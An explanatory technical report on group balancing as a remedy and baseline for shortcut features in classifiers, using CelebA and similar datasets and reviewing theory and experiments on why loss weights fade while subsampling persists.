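# Rebalancing training data against a known shortcut feature, and its use as a baseline for robust learning

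## What a shortcut feature is and how balancing removes it

A classifier is a program that assigns labels to inputs, such as "blond" or "not blond" to photographs of faces. It learns from training data, which are examples that already have the right label. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers fit those examples. Any pattern in the examples can improve the fit, even one that a person wouldn't count as evidence. If most of the blond people in the photographs are women, make-up predicts the label "blond" to some degree, and the classifier can come to depend on make-up as well as hair.

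A shortcut feature, often called a spurious feature, predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. The core feature is what the task is about, and it predicts the label wherever people use the model. In the hair example, hair colour is the core feature and the person's sex is a shortcut. The link between a shortcut and a label can be real. Celebrity women may well be blond more often than celebrity men, but a classifier that relies on this link will still fail on blond men.

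Developers who know the shortcut and have its value for every training example can change the proportions in which the examples enter training until the shortcut no longer predicts the label. This method, called group balancing, takes a few lines of code. Researchers use it both as a remedy and as a baseline for evaluating more elaborate methods.

### Four groups of photographs

CelebA, a public collection of celebrity portraits, is a standard test bed for the problem. Each portrait carries annotations for a list of traits, among them blond hair and a two-valued attribute for male or female. A group, in this field, means all examples that share one label and one value of the shortcut feature, so two hair labels and two sexes make four groups. The annotations that say which value of the shortcut each example has are the group labels. Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple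 data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, give the counts for the 162,770 training images:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 |
| Not blond | 71,629 | 66,874 |

24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men are blond, and 94% of the blond people are women. Blond men make up 0.85% of the data. They are the minority group, a small group in which the shortcut predicts the wrong label.

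Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over the training data without rebalancing them. The loss measures how wrong the classifier's answer is on one example. If group g contains n_g of the n examples and has average loss L_g, ERM minimises the sum of (n_g/n)·L_g over the groups. In CelebA, the weight n_g/n is 0.44 for non-blond women, 0.41 for non-blond men, 0.14 for blond women and less than 0.01 for blond men. A classifier could therefore get every blond man wrong and lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy.

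For that reason, researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model is least accurate. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a ResNet50, a common image-recognition network, on the hair-colour task with standard settings. On new photographs, its average accuracy was 94.8% and its worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. On the training photographs, its worst-group accuracy was 99.9%. The network had fitted nearly every training image, including the rare ones, but what it learned about the rare group did not generalize to new faces.

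Other datasets have the same structure. Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by pasting birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land, so 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the task is to say whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. When the second sentence contains a word such as "never" or "nothing", 76.1% of pairs are contradictions, compared with 30.0% of other pairs. In CivilComments, the task is to say whether an online comment is toxic, and the shortcut is the mention of a demographic identity.

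### Three ways to make the groups count equally

Group balancing replaces the unequal factors n_g/n with equal ones, so each of CelebA's four groups contributes a quarter of the training objective. There are three ways to do this.

Subsampling discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest. In CelebA, that means keeping all 1,387 blond men and a random 1,387 images from each of the other three groups, for a total of 5,548 images, or 3.4% of the data. This keeps about one in sixteen of the blond women and one in fifty of the non-blond women.

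Resampling keeps every image but draws those from small groups more often. On average, a training batch of 128 CelebA images contains about one blond man under plain random drawing and 32 under group-balanced drawing. Group-balanced drawing selects each image n/(4·n_g) times as often as plain random drawing does, where n is the number of training images and n_g is the number in that image's group. This factor is 162,770/(4 × 1,387), or about 29.3, for a blond man and about 0.57 for a non-blond woman.

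Loss reweighting also keeps every image and doesn't change how images are sampled, but it multiplies each example's loss by the same factor, n/(4·n_g). Each group's share of the total weight is then (n_g/n) × n/(4·n_g) = 1/4, whatever its size. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) write the weight as one over the group's share of the data, or about 117 for a blond man. This is four times the weight given here for every group, so the same model minimises the objective.

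Resampling and loss reweighting optimize the same objective. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), which calls the three methods subsetting, upsampling and upweighting, notes that the last two are equivalent in expectation. Single training steps can still differ considerably. Under loss reweighting, about a third of 128-image batches contain no blond man, and each image of a blond man that does appear has the weight of 29 ordinary images. Under resampling, blond men appear regularly, but the same 1,387 images are repeated many times. The literature uses the names of these methods inconsistently. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues use "reweighting" for a change in the sampling probability, which this section calls resampling. The "upweighting" baseline in the 2019 paper by Sagawa and colleagues also draws from each group with equal probability.

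Importance weighting, an identity from statistics, justifies balancing. Suppose the data come from a distribution q, but we want an average under another distribution π. Averaging over q, with each example weighted by π/q, gives the average under π. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) covers the many uses of this identity and notes that the weighted average is right in expectation but numerically unstable when the sample is small. In CelebA, the classifier still has only 1,387 photographs from which to learn about blond men, whatever their weight. The identity also applies to the training objective, not to the model that training produces. In large networks trained for a long time, the weights can lose much of their effect, while subsampling remains effective.

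### A milder weight, and one that leaves the shortcut in place

The shortcut stops predicting the label when the two are statistically independent. This doesn't require groups of equal size and is possible at any overall rate of blond hair. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) derives the weight that achieves this, for fairness problems such as hiring records that favour men. The weight is P(y)P(a)/P(y,a), where P(y) is the share of examples with label y, P(a) is the share with shortcut value a, and P(y,a) is the share with both. This is the share the group would have under independence, divided by its actual share. In the paper's example, five of ten job applicants are women and six of the ten get a positive decision, so under independence 30% of the applicants would be successful women. The actual figure is 20%, so each of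 these women gets a weight of 1.5.

For CelebA, the independence weight of a blond man is about 7.3, a quarter of the weight under full group balancing. Blond women lose weight because there are more of them than there would be if hair color and gender were independent, whereas full balancing raises the weight of both blond men and blond women. The weighted data are still 14.9% blond and 58% women, as in the original. Kamiran and Calders had a practical reason to preserve the overall rate of positive decisions, since a bank can grant only a limited number of loans. However, the milder weighting leaves blond men with only about 6% of the total weight in the objective.

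Class balancing, a third scheme, needs no group labels. It gives each label the same total weight regardless of the shortcut, so in CelebA blond people get half the weight and everyone else gets the other half. The table compares the schemes, with weights and resulting blond rates calculated from the counts above.

| Scheme | Weight, blond women | Weight, blond men | Weight, non-blond women | Weight, non-blond men | Blond rate, women | Blond rate, men |
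|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data as they come | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 24.2% | 2.0% |
| Class balancing | 3.35 | 3.35 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 64.6% | 10.6% |
| Independence weight | 0.62 | 7.34 | 1.12 | 0.87 | 14.9% | 14.9% |
| Group balancing | 1.78 | 29.34 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 50% | 50% |

Class balancing leaves the shortcut in place and by one measure makes it more predictive, since the gap in blond rates between women and men grows from 22 percentage points to 54. In the original data, most women are not blond, so the best guess from sex alone is "not blond" for everyone. After class balancing, the rule "women are blond, men are not" is right for 71% of the weighted data. The odds of being blond remain about 15 times as high for women as for men, because the scheme multiplies the weights of blond women and blond men by the same number, which cancels in the ratio. Class balancing can still raise worst-group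 accuracy because it more than triples the weight of blond men, and Youbi Idrissi and colleagues recommend it as a baseline where group labels are lacking. Any gain comes from giving the rare label more weight, as the link between the label and the shortcut remains.

### Why not simply delete the feature

Removing sex from the training data can fail to stop a model from relying on it, because other features may carry the same information. In a photograph, no single part of the image holds that information, so it is hard to say what removing it would mean. In tabular data one can drop the column, and Kamiran and Calders tested the effect. They trained a decision tree on US census records to predict who earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, and measured the difference between the share of men and the share of women predicted to have a high income. The difference was 16.48 percentage points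 with the sex column and 16.65 without it, because the other columns, which include occupation, marital status and the entry "husband" or "wife", contain much the same information. On Dutch census data, dropping the column reduced the difference by about half, from 34.91 points to 17.92.

Changing the proportions reduced the gap more. A variant of resampling that duplicates or drops cases starting with those nearest the decision boundary cut the gap on the US data to 3.32 points, while accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. Plain reweighting and uniform resampling gave a worse trade-off between gap and accuracy, though Kamiran and Calders still judged their performance reasonable.

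Text can also retain traces of a feature after its obvious markers are removed. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 short online biographies and trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation. In one version they removed first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms". To test whether the stripped biographies still revealed gender, they trained new classifiers to predict it from a sample of 42,000, with 1,000 women and 1,000 men from each of 21 occupations. Because the sample was balanced, occupation gave no clue to gender, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. A simple word-count model reached 65.5% accuracy on balanced test data, and a neural network reached 68.2%. Much of the signal came from words such as "women", "husband" and "mother", but so many words correlated with gender that De-Arteaga and colleagues judged it infeasible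 to delete them all. Stripping the biographies did narrow the gaps in how well the occupation classifiers recognised men and women in the same occupation, though some gaps stayed large.

Balancing leaves traces in the data but makes them useless for predicting the label. Suppose, with invented figures, that make-up is visible in 80% of the women's portraits and 5% of the men's, whatever the hair colour. In the original data, 94% of blond people and 52% of non-blond people are women, so make-up shows in about 76% of the blond portraits and 44% of the others, and a classifier can use it to help predict hair colour. After group balancing, women are half of each hair-colour class, and make-up shows in 42.5% of both. The same holds for any other trace whose frequency depends on sex alone, including traces nobody has thought of. The main advantage over deletion is therefore that nobody has to list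 the traces.

Weights change how much each group counts, but not what the examples inside a group look like. *Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (2021) uses this fact in a proof, which assumes that the distribution of inputs, given the label and the shortcut, stays the same from one setting to another. Under the independence weight, any classifier's expected loss then equals its expected loss in a setting where the label and the shortcut are unrelated.

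Because of the proviso "whatever the hair colour", that result does not make every trace of the shortcut worthless. Female physicians might, for example, work in obstetrics more often than male ones. The word "obstetrics" would then be a trace of gender among physicians, but it would also be good evidence that the person is a physician, even after balancing. An occupation classifier should use that evidence, since the word bears on the task. A second shortcut that nobody recorded would also survive balancing if it has its own link to the label, which is less desirable. The classifier may also still represent gender internally, because the balanced objective only removes the reward for basing the answer on gender alone.

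### A floor for some methods, a ceiling for others

A baseline is a simple method that researchers compare with a more elaborate one. Group balancing can have two opposite roles in these comparisons, depending on which labels the elaborate method has.

A new method that uses group labels should at least outperform balancing. The usual example is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which keeps shifting weight during training to whichever group has the highest loss. Both methods need to know the group of every training example, so group DRO's added complexity is justified only if it does better. Sagawa and colleagues compared it with group-balanced sampling in their 2019 paper. They expected a difference because some groups are harder to fit than others, so equal weight need not bring equal loss. For convex losses, where training has no false minima to get stuck in, they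 proved that some fixed set of weights reaches the same solution as group DRO, though finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. For neural networks, whose losses are not convex, such weights may not exist. Group DRO did better in their tests, but Youbi Idrissi and colleagues later found the two about level on three of four standard datasets, with group DRO clearly better only on MultiNLI. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for data that mix several sources, still presents resampling and reweighting as competitive baselines. Neither balancing nor group DRO needs group labels once the model is in use.

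Methods that don't use group labels can be compared with a model trained on group-balanced data. Just Train Twice, for example, trains a first model briefly, then trains a second model on data in which the examples the first got wrong are repeated many times, in the hope that these fall mostly in the minority groups. The model trained on balanced data serves as a ceiling because its training used the group information that such methods have to infer. This report calls it the balanced reference model, while papers usually call it an oracle or skyline. The gap in performance between it and the model trained without group labels estimates how much the missing labels would have helped.

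The "ceiling" is a convention, not a mathematical limit. A reference model trained on 3.4% of the data may not make the best use of its labels, in which case a method without labels can outperform it. *SAGE* (2026) reports that on the image dataset MetaShift, DISC, which uses no group labels, has a worst-group accuracy of 73.5%, compared with 72.8% for DFR, which refits a network's last layer on group-balanced data. The difference is well within the error bars.

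Many methods that train without group labels still use them in a separate validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop training. *SAGE* reports that Just Train Twice's worst-group accuracy on CelebA falls from 81.1% to 40.6% when the validation set has no group labels.

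## Theory of why weights fade and discarded data do not

Most of the theory of why the effect of weighting examples fades in long training, while the effect of subsampling lasts, comes from studying linear classifiers that can fit every training example. These classifiers are simple enough for exact proofs, and large networks can also fit all their training data.

### A weight becomes an offset

A linear classifier for two labels, +1 and −1, multiplies each input feature by a parameter and predicts the sign of the sum. This sum is the score of input x, written θ·x, where θ is the list of parameters. The margin of an example with label y is m = y(θ·x). It is positive when the classifier is right, and it grows as the score moves further to the correct side of zero. A dataset is linearly separable if some θ gives every example a positive margin.

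The exponential loss of an example is exp(−m). The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−m)), is more common in practice, but the two nearly coincide once the margin exceeds 3 or 4. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks, has the same exponential tail. Multiplying the exponential loss by a weight w gives

w·exp(−m) = exp(−(m − log w)).

A weighted example therefore has the same loss as an unweighted one whose margin is smaller by log w. Under full group balancing, an image of a blond man in CelebA has 51.6 times the weight of an image of a non-blond woman, so its margin must be larger by log 51.6, or 3.9, for the two losses to be equal. If the woman's image has a margin of 4, the man's must have a margin of 7.9, nearly twice as much. If hers has a margin of 40, his must have 43.9, only a tenth more.

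Margins keep growing because the loss has no minimum on separable data. Once every example is classified correctly, doubling all the parameters doubles every margin and lowers the loss without changing any prediction. The offset stays at 3.9 while the margins grow without limit.

Two examples on a line are enough to follow the boundary. Put a minority example at +1 and a majority example at −1, and let the score be s(x − b), where b is the position of the boundary and s the steepness. With a weight of 51.6 on the minority example, the loss is

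51.6·exp(−s(1 − b)) + exp(−s(1 + b)),

and for a given s it is smallest at b = −log(51.6)/(2s), or about −1.97/s. At s = 4 the boundary lies at −0.49, halfway from the midpoint to the majority example. At s = 40 it lies at −0.05. It ends up at the midpoint, as it would with equal weights.

### The limit is the same for all positive weights

The argument carries over to any number of examples and features. Write θ as s·u, where s is its length and u its direction, and let d be the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example, example j. The total weighted loss L is at least the loss of example j alone. It is at most what it would be if every example were as close as j:

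w_j·exp(−s·d) ≤ L ≤ (sum of all weights)·exp(−s·d).

Taking logarithms and dividing by −s gives

d − log(sum of all weights)/s ≤ −log(L)/s ≤ d − log(w_j)/s.

The weights appear only in terms divided by s, so when s is large, the direction with the largest d has the lowest loss, whatever the weights. That direction defines the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. The boundary depends only on those examples, which are called support vectors.

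This identifies the best direction for each size of θ, but training might not follow it. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent does follow it for unweighted losses with an exponential tail. After t steps, the parameters equal the maximum-margin solution times log t, plus a remainder that stays bounded for almost all datasets. This holds from any starting point if the step size is small enough. The proof uses the fact that each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to exp(−m), so once margins are large, only the examples nearest the decision boundary contribute noticeably. The result doesn't extend to optimizers with adaptive step sizes, such as Adam, which can converge to a different direction.

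The result extends immediately to whole-number weights. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, point out that giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and extra copies don't change which boundary is farthest from the data. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, show that for any weights between 1/M and M, with M fixed, the gap between the current direction and the maximum-margin direction shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by log t. The weights affect only that constant, so they can speed up convergence, especially if they favour examples near the boundary, but they don't change the end point.

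The weights fade only if the data are separable, meaning that a linear boundary can classify every example correctly. Xu and colleagues show that otherwise the weights have a permanent influence through the part of the data that overlaps. A small model that cannot fit all its training data must trade errors on one group against errors on another, and the weights determine the balance.

The theoretical results are weaker for neural networks. Xu and colleagues prove that as a penalty on parameter size shrinks to zero, the smallest margin, rescaled for parameter size, approaches the largest value the network can reach, again regardless of how the examples are weighted. The proof assumes that the network separates its training data and that its output scales with a power of its parameters, which rules out bias terms. The result also covers only the size of the margin, and two networks with the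 same margin can still disagree about new inputs.

Convergence is also extremely slow. Soudry and colleagues show that the loss falls roughly as 1/t, but the margins of the nearest examples grow only as log t. Raising those margins from 4 to 40 at a constant step size would take e^36, or about 4 × 10^15, times as many steps. The limit theorem therefore gives the direction in which training moves, but only experiments can measure when the weights stop mattering in a realistic run.

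### Discarding examples changes the boundary itself

The argument doesn't apply to subsampling, because subsampling can remove support vectors. In a majority group 51.6 times the size of the smallest, each example has about a 2% chance of being kept. If subsampling drops the majority example at −1, the boundary moves to halfway between +1 and the nearest remaining majority example, which is farther from +1. This shift doesn't shrink as the parameters grow.

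Discarding data moves the boundary but doesn't necessarily improve it. Standard learning theory suggests that it could make things worse, because fewer examples leave more classifiers that fit them all, and a guarantee covering every such classifier gets weaker. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) instead analyze only the maximum-margin classifier in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* Its boundary depends on the most extreme examples of each group, and a larger sample usually contains more extreme ones.

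In the simplest case, there is one feature and two labels of unequal frequency, and the feature is normally distributed with the same spread but a different mean for each label. CelebA, for example, has 71,629 non-blond women and 1,387 blond men. In a normal sample of the larger size, the most extreme value typically lies about 4.2 standard deviations from the mean, compared with about 3.2 in the smaller. The maximum-margin boundary is halfway between the two labels' closest values, so the larger sample shifts it about half a standard deviation towards the minority. Making the samples equal removes this shift, apart from chance variation. If the values are instead uniform over a fixed interval, both samples reach almost to the edge, so the boundary is already near the middle, which leaves nothing for subsampling to correct.

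Chaudhuri and colleagues then add a shortcut. Their four groups have the same round distribution around different centres. The label shifts the centre along one axis, the core feature, and the shortcut shifts it along a perpendicular axis. The two majority groups have p examples each and the two minority groups have m each, with p much larger than m, and the data are separable with high probability. The classifier that performs best on its worst group ignores the shortcut axis.

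Whether ordinary training finds that classifier depends on how far the groups spread. Within one label, the majority and minority groups have different centres along the shortcut axis, and each group's reach is the distance from its centre to its most extreme examples. If the majority group's reach exceeds the minority group's by more than the distance between the centres, the minority examples fall inside the majority group's range and no longer affect the outer edge of their class. Ordinary training then converges to the classifier it would have learned without them. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that, under this condition, subsampling gives a lower worst-group error with high probability. They also prove that if the difference in reach becomes negligible compared with the distance between the centres, as with uniform distributions, ordinary training converges to the best classifier without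 subsampling.

The condition is hard to meet at realistic group sizes. For normal distributions with the two CelebA counts above, the difference in reach is about one standard deviation. The theorem would therefore apply only if the shortcut separated the group centres by less than that, which would make the shortcut hard to detect in any single example.

To check their theory on real data, Chaudhuri and colleagues reduced the features of a trained ResNet50 to four dimensions, where the theory applies best, and fitted a linear classifier. Balancing by subsampling raised worst-group accuracy from 66% to 89% on Waterbirds and from 40% to 83% on CelebA. The groups had longer tails than a uniform distribution would. Both findings fit the theory, but the comparison didn't vary the tails, so it can't show that the tails caused the gain.

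### The cost of memorising examples

Sagawa and colleagues (2020) explain the advantage of subsampling differently. Their linear model has a core feature, a shortcut feature and a very large number of noise features. Because each example's noise is nearly unique, the classifier can memorise a training example by using its noise to classify it correctly without affecting any other prediction. Each memorised example makes the classifier's parameters larger, and the maximum-margin classifier is the one with the smallest parameters that gives every example a margin of at least 1.

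A classifier that relies on the shortcut has to memorise the minority examples, for which the shortcut is wrong, while one that relies on the core feature has to memorise the examples in every group for which that feature is too noisy. Sagawa and colleagues prove that the squared size of the parameters can be as low as a constant plus a multiple of the number of minority examples for the shortcut classifier, but is at least a multiple of the total number of examples for the core-feature classifier. If the minority is small enough, relying on the shortcut therefore allows smaller parameters.

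If a training set has 200,000 majority and 100 minority examples, and the core feature has means of +1 and −1 with noise of standard deviation 1, the core feature alone misclassifies about 16% of the examples. A classifier that relies on it must then memorise about 32,000 examples, while one that relies on the shortcut must memorise 100. Subsampling to equal groups leaves 200 examples, of which the core feature misclassifies about 32 and the shortcut still misclassifies 100, so relying on the core feature now requires less memorisation. Reweighting can't achieve this, because giving an example more weight is like adding copies of it, and a classifier that has memorised one copy has memorised all of them.

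The theorem covers the failure on the full data. With these proportions, the maximum-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least two-thirds, worse than guessing, if the shortcut is sufficiently noise-free and there are enough noise features. A reweighted model without noise features cannot memorise, and its worst-group error stays below one-quarter in a comparable setting with unlimited data. The theorem doesn't cover subsampling. Sagawa and colleagues infer its benefit from the comparison of weight norms and test it in experiments.

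The two explanations apply to nearly opposite cases. In the example above, the theorem of Sagawa and colleagues applies only when the shortcut's two values are more than 30 standard deviations apart, whereas that of Chaudhuri and colleagues applies only when they are barely separated. The difference comes from the core feature. In Chaudhuri and colleagues' bell-curve case, the core feature alone separates the training data, so a strong shortcut does not reduce how much the model must memorise. In the model of Sagawa and colleagues, the core feature is noisy, and a clean shortcut greatly reduces memorisation. Photographs are probably closer to the second case, since hair colour is sometimes hard to judge and large networks can memorise, but neither theorem describes a deep network trained on images.

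### Losses that make weights last

Wang and colleagues argue that weights fade because the loss has an exponential tail, not because models are large. They propose a loss that falls more slowly, as 1/m^α for some positive α once the margin m is large. A weight then multiplies the margin an example needs to reach a given loss, instead of adding a fixed amount to it. With α = 1, an example of weight 51.6 needs 51.6 times the margin of an ordinary example to have the same loss, whether the ordinary example's margin is 4 or 40.

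In the example with two points on a line, the boundary under this loss settles at −0.76, where the minority example is √51.6, or about 7.2, times as far away as the majority example. It stays there however steep the classifier becomes. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that, for linear classifiers on separable data, gradient descent converges to the direction that minimises the sum of w_i/m_i^α among directions that classify every example correctly. Every example keeps some influence on the result, and those with larger weights get larger margins.

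Wang and colleagues showed that a lasting effect can improve predictions when two labels have unequal frequency, each label has its own cluster of examples, and there are far more dimensions than examples. Their theorem uses α = 1 and a minority weight of about the cube of the imbalance, so if one label is 10 times as common as the other, the weight is about 1,000 instead of the usual 10. The error on balanced test data then falls to zero as the sample grows, while the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least one-eighth. In a simulation with 100 examples and a million dimensions, the cubed weight gave the lowest error at every imbalance they tried, though the ordinary weight also did well when the imbalance was small.

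These proofs cover only rare labels, but the experiments with neural networks also cover shortcuts. They use a version of the CIFAR-10 images with unequal numbers of each label, and CelebA, where hair is linked to sex. The new loss consistently did better than reweighted cross-entropy, by as much as 9% in test accuracy. So a model's ability to fit all its training data doesn't by itself make weights useless. But someone has to choose the tail of the loss and the power to which the weights are raised, and subsampling requires neither choice.

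### Stopping before the weights fade

Another remedy keeps the usual loss and prevents the parameters from growing. Xu and colleagues note that early stopping and a strong penalty on parameter size both do this, so weights have a clear effect under either. In the two-point example, holding s at 4 keeps the boundary at −0.49 permanently. Xu and colleagues add that a stronger effect does not necessarily improve predictions on new data, because the same restrictions also change the margins.

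Early stopping also matters because of the order in which a model learns. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Under ordinary training, the network learned to distinguish the two common digits from each other by step 40, common digits from rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other only at step 183. With reweighting, it had learned all these distinctions to a similar degree by step 70.

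To explain the pattern, they analyse a simplified model in which every training example has its own freely adjustable feature vector and the loss is the squared error. The model can match every target exactly, so any positive weights lead to the same final fit, but the weights change how long the model takes to learn each distinction. That time is inversely proportional to how strongly the distinction shows in the training labels, and a distinction between common classes shows more strongly because more examples carry it. If the common classes are R times as large as the rare ones, ordinary training takes √R times as long to learn the last distinction as the first (3.2 times for R = 10). Reweighting by the inverse square root of class frequency reduces this ratio to 1.13 for R = 10, and the ratio never exceeds 1.41 however large R becomes.

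If a run stops between the first and the last distinction, how it treats rare classes therefore depends heavily on the weights. The analysis covers how well a model fits training data from rare classes. It doesn't cover minority groups within a class or accuracy on new examples. It is plausible that blond men benefit from reweighting for the same reason, but Zhao and Thrampoulidis don't prove it.

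For resampling, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest a further reason why short training helps: it resembles subsampling. A single draw from N examples misses a given one with probability 1 − 1/N, and k draws all miss it with probability (1 − 1/N)^k. The expected number of distinct examples after k draws is therefore

N(1 − (1 − 1/N)^k).

In CelebA, group-balanced resampling takes half its draws from the 138,503 non-blond images. An epoch has as many draws as there are training images, so about 81,400 of them are from the non-blond images. These draws cover about 44% of the non-blond images after one epoch and about 83% after three.

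Youbi Idrissi and colleagues report that their best resampled CelebA model saw 44% of the non-blond images, and they describe it as stopping after three epochs. Their formula gives 44% for one epoch. Their list of best settings has the model stopping after 6.2 epochs on average, by which point it would have seen about 97% of the non-blond images. Even after one epoch, resampling only loosely resembles subsampling, since 44% of the non-blond images is about 61,500 and subsampling keeps only 2,774. For this model, the limited growth of the parameters is a likelier explanation than unseen data, especially since its settings also included a strong penalty on parameter size.

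### Independence is not invariance

Suppose balancing works as intended and the classifier finds the best solution for the balanced data. The shortcut alone then gives no information about the label, but it can still help predict the label when combined with another feature.

Imagine, with invented numbers, a brightness reading that is 1 for blond hair and −1 for other hair, plus an effect of the lighting. In one collection of portraits, photographers light women brightly, which adds 1, and men dimly, which subtracts 1. The four groups are equally large. A reading of 0 could come from a blond man or a non-blond woman, so the reading alone allows 75% accuracy and the person's sex alone only 50%. Together they allow 100%, for instance with the rule that a woman is blond if the reading is above 1 and a man if it is above −1. Training on balanced data rewards this rule. In a second collection,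 also balanced, photographers reverse the lighting:

| | Reading, first collection | Prediction | Reading, second collection | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 2 | Blond | 0 | Not blond (wrong) |
| Blond men | 0 | Blond | 2 | Blond |
| Non-blond women | 0 | Not blond | −2 | Not blond |
| Non-blond men | −2 | Not blond | 0 | Blond (wrong) |

The rule's accuracy falls to 50%, below the 75% still achievable from the reading alone, although sex and hair colour are independent in both collections. Group balancing makes the shortcut independent of the label, so the shortcut doesn't predict the label in the data. But a classifier is invariant only if its prediction stays the same when the shortcut changes and the core feature doesn't, and the rule in the example doesn't meet this condition.

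The guarantee for weighted training in *Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* doesn't apply here, because the change in lighting alters how the members of each group look. The model of Chaudhuri and colleagues also excludes the problem, because it places the core feature and the shortcut on separate axes with equal spread in every group. The shortcut axis therefore contains no information that could help correct the core feature.

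## Experiments on model size, training length and the way of balancing

The limit theorems describe what training converges to if it continues indefinitely. To see what happens in runs of realistic length, several research groups have trained networks with different example weights, numbers of epochs, model sizes or balancing methods.

### Class weights over a thousand epochs

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a small image network to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The training set was already balanced, with 5,000 images of each animal. They weighted the two classes in 17 ratios, from 256:1 to 1:256, and trained for 1,000 epochs each time. They measured the share of images that the network classified as dogs, which should rise with the weight on dogs if weights have a lasting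 effect.

Early in training, the weight affected the share of test images that the networks labelled as dogs. The differences then shrank, and after 1,000 epochs there was no clear relation between the weight and this share, whether the images showed cats and dogs, the other eight classes or random noise. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings also gave an individual test image the same label, while networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time. This comparison somewhat understates the effect of the weights, because each weighting's label was a majority vote among nine networks, which removes much of the random variation, whereas the 78% compares single networks.

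A clear photograph of a cat is a cat under any weighting, so the ideal classifier for this task is always the same, which might explain why the weights had little effect. Byrd and Lipton therefore flipped the labels of 5% of the training images in each class. The weights still made little difference, because the network could fit the wrong labels too.

The effect of the weights took much longer to fade than a normal training run lasts. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, which means they trained this pretrained language model further, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. Fine-tuning BERT usually takes three or four epochs, but with the more extreme weights, the share of pairs it classified as paraphrases took over 100 epochs to settle. In all their experiments, the models began to converge long after they had fitted every training example. Someone who fine-tunes BERT for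 the usual time would therefore still see an effect of the weights.

L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, restored some of the weights' effect, but dropout, which switches off a random half of the hidden units at each training step, did not. This fits the theory, since of the two only L2 regularisation keeps the parameters from growing. Using L2 regularisation creates a practical problem, because the effect of a weight then depends on the strength of an unrelated penalty, and Byrd and Lipton know of no principled way to choose that strength.

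The result for batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard range, is harder to explain. The weights still affected a residual network with batch normalisation after 1,000 epochs, but this effect disappeared when Byrd and Lipton removed the normalisation. Limited parameter growth does not readily explain this, because the final layer still had large parameters and produced large scores. Byrd and Lipton leave the mechanism open.

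They also removed part of one class from the training set. This clearly shifted the network's predictions towards the other class, and reweighting the loss to compensate didn't shift them back. However, the experiments involve no shortcut feature, and they measure the balance of predictions between classes, not accuracy on a minority group.

### Larger models under reweighting and subsampling

Sagawa and colleagues tested the effect of model size on data with a shortcut. For CelebA, they trained a ten-layer ResNet and varied its width from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they used a fixed, pretrained network to turn each photograph into features, formed between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of these, and fitted a linear classifier to the combinations. They also built a synthetic dataset and treated it the same way. The table gives the worst-group error on test data, which is 100% minus worst-group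 accuracy.

| | Ordinary training, any size | Loss reweighting, best small model | Loss reweighting, models with no training errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | over 50% | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | about 44% | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Synthetic data | over 48% | 28.5% | about 55% |

Reweighting worked only in models too small to fit all their training data. The best CelebA model was the narrowest, and it misclassified 12.4% of its worst training group. Larger models had a lower average error, so a developer who looked only at that would have picked a model that misclassifies most blond men.

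With subsampling, larger models had lower error both on the worst group and on average. A large CelebA network trained on 3.4% of the images had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small reweighted network had a similar average error, 11.3%, but a worst-group error of 25.6%. Subsampling still gave a higher average error than ordinary training, which reached 4.6% with the widest network.

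Part of the subsampled CelebA networks' advantage could also come from shorter training. They trained for 500 epochs and the others for 50, but their epochs were so short that they processed only about a third as many images in total.

These results fit the memorisation explanation that Sagawa and colleagues gave for their linear model. A small model can't memorise the minority examples, and reweighting makes errors on them count heavily in the loss, so the model has to use the core feature. The large models made no training errors on the smallest groups but had their highest test error on those groups.

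The synthetic data allowed a more direct test. Each of the 3,000 examples consists of 100 noisy readings of the core feature and 100 of the shortcut. The core readings have 100 times the noise variance of the shortcut readings, and the shortcut agrees with the label in 90% of examples. A large model achieved the lowest worst-group error when Sagawa and colleagues replaced the shortcut readings with pure noise, and also when they kept the shortcut but made the groups equal in size. Making the shortcut noisier also helped large models. With unequal groups, small models had an advantage only when the shortcut was no noisier than the core feature.

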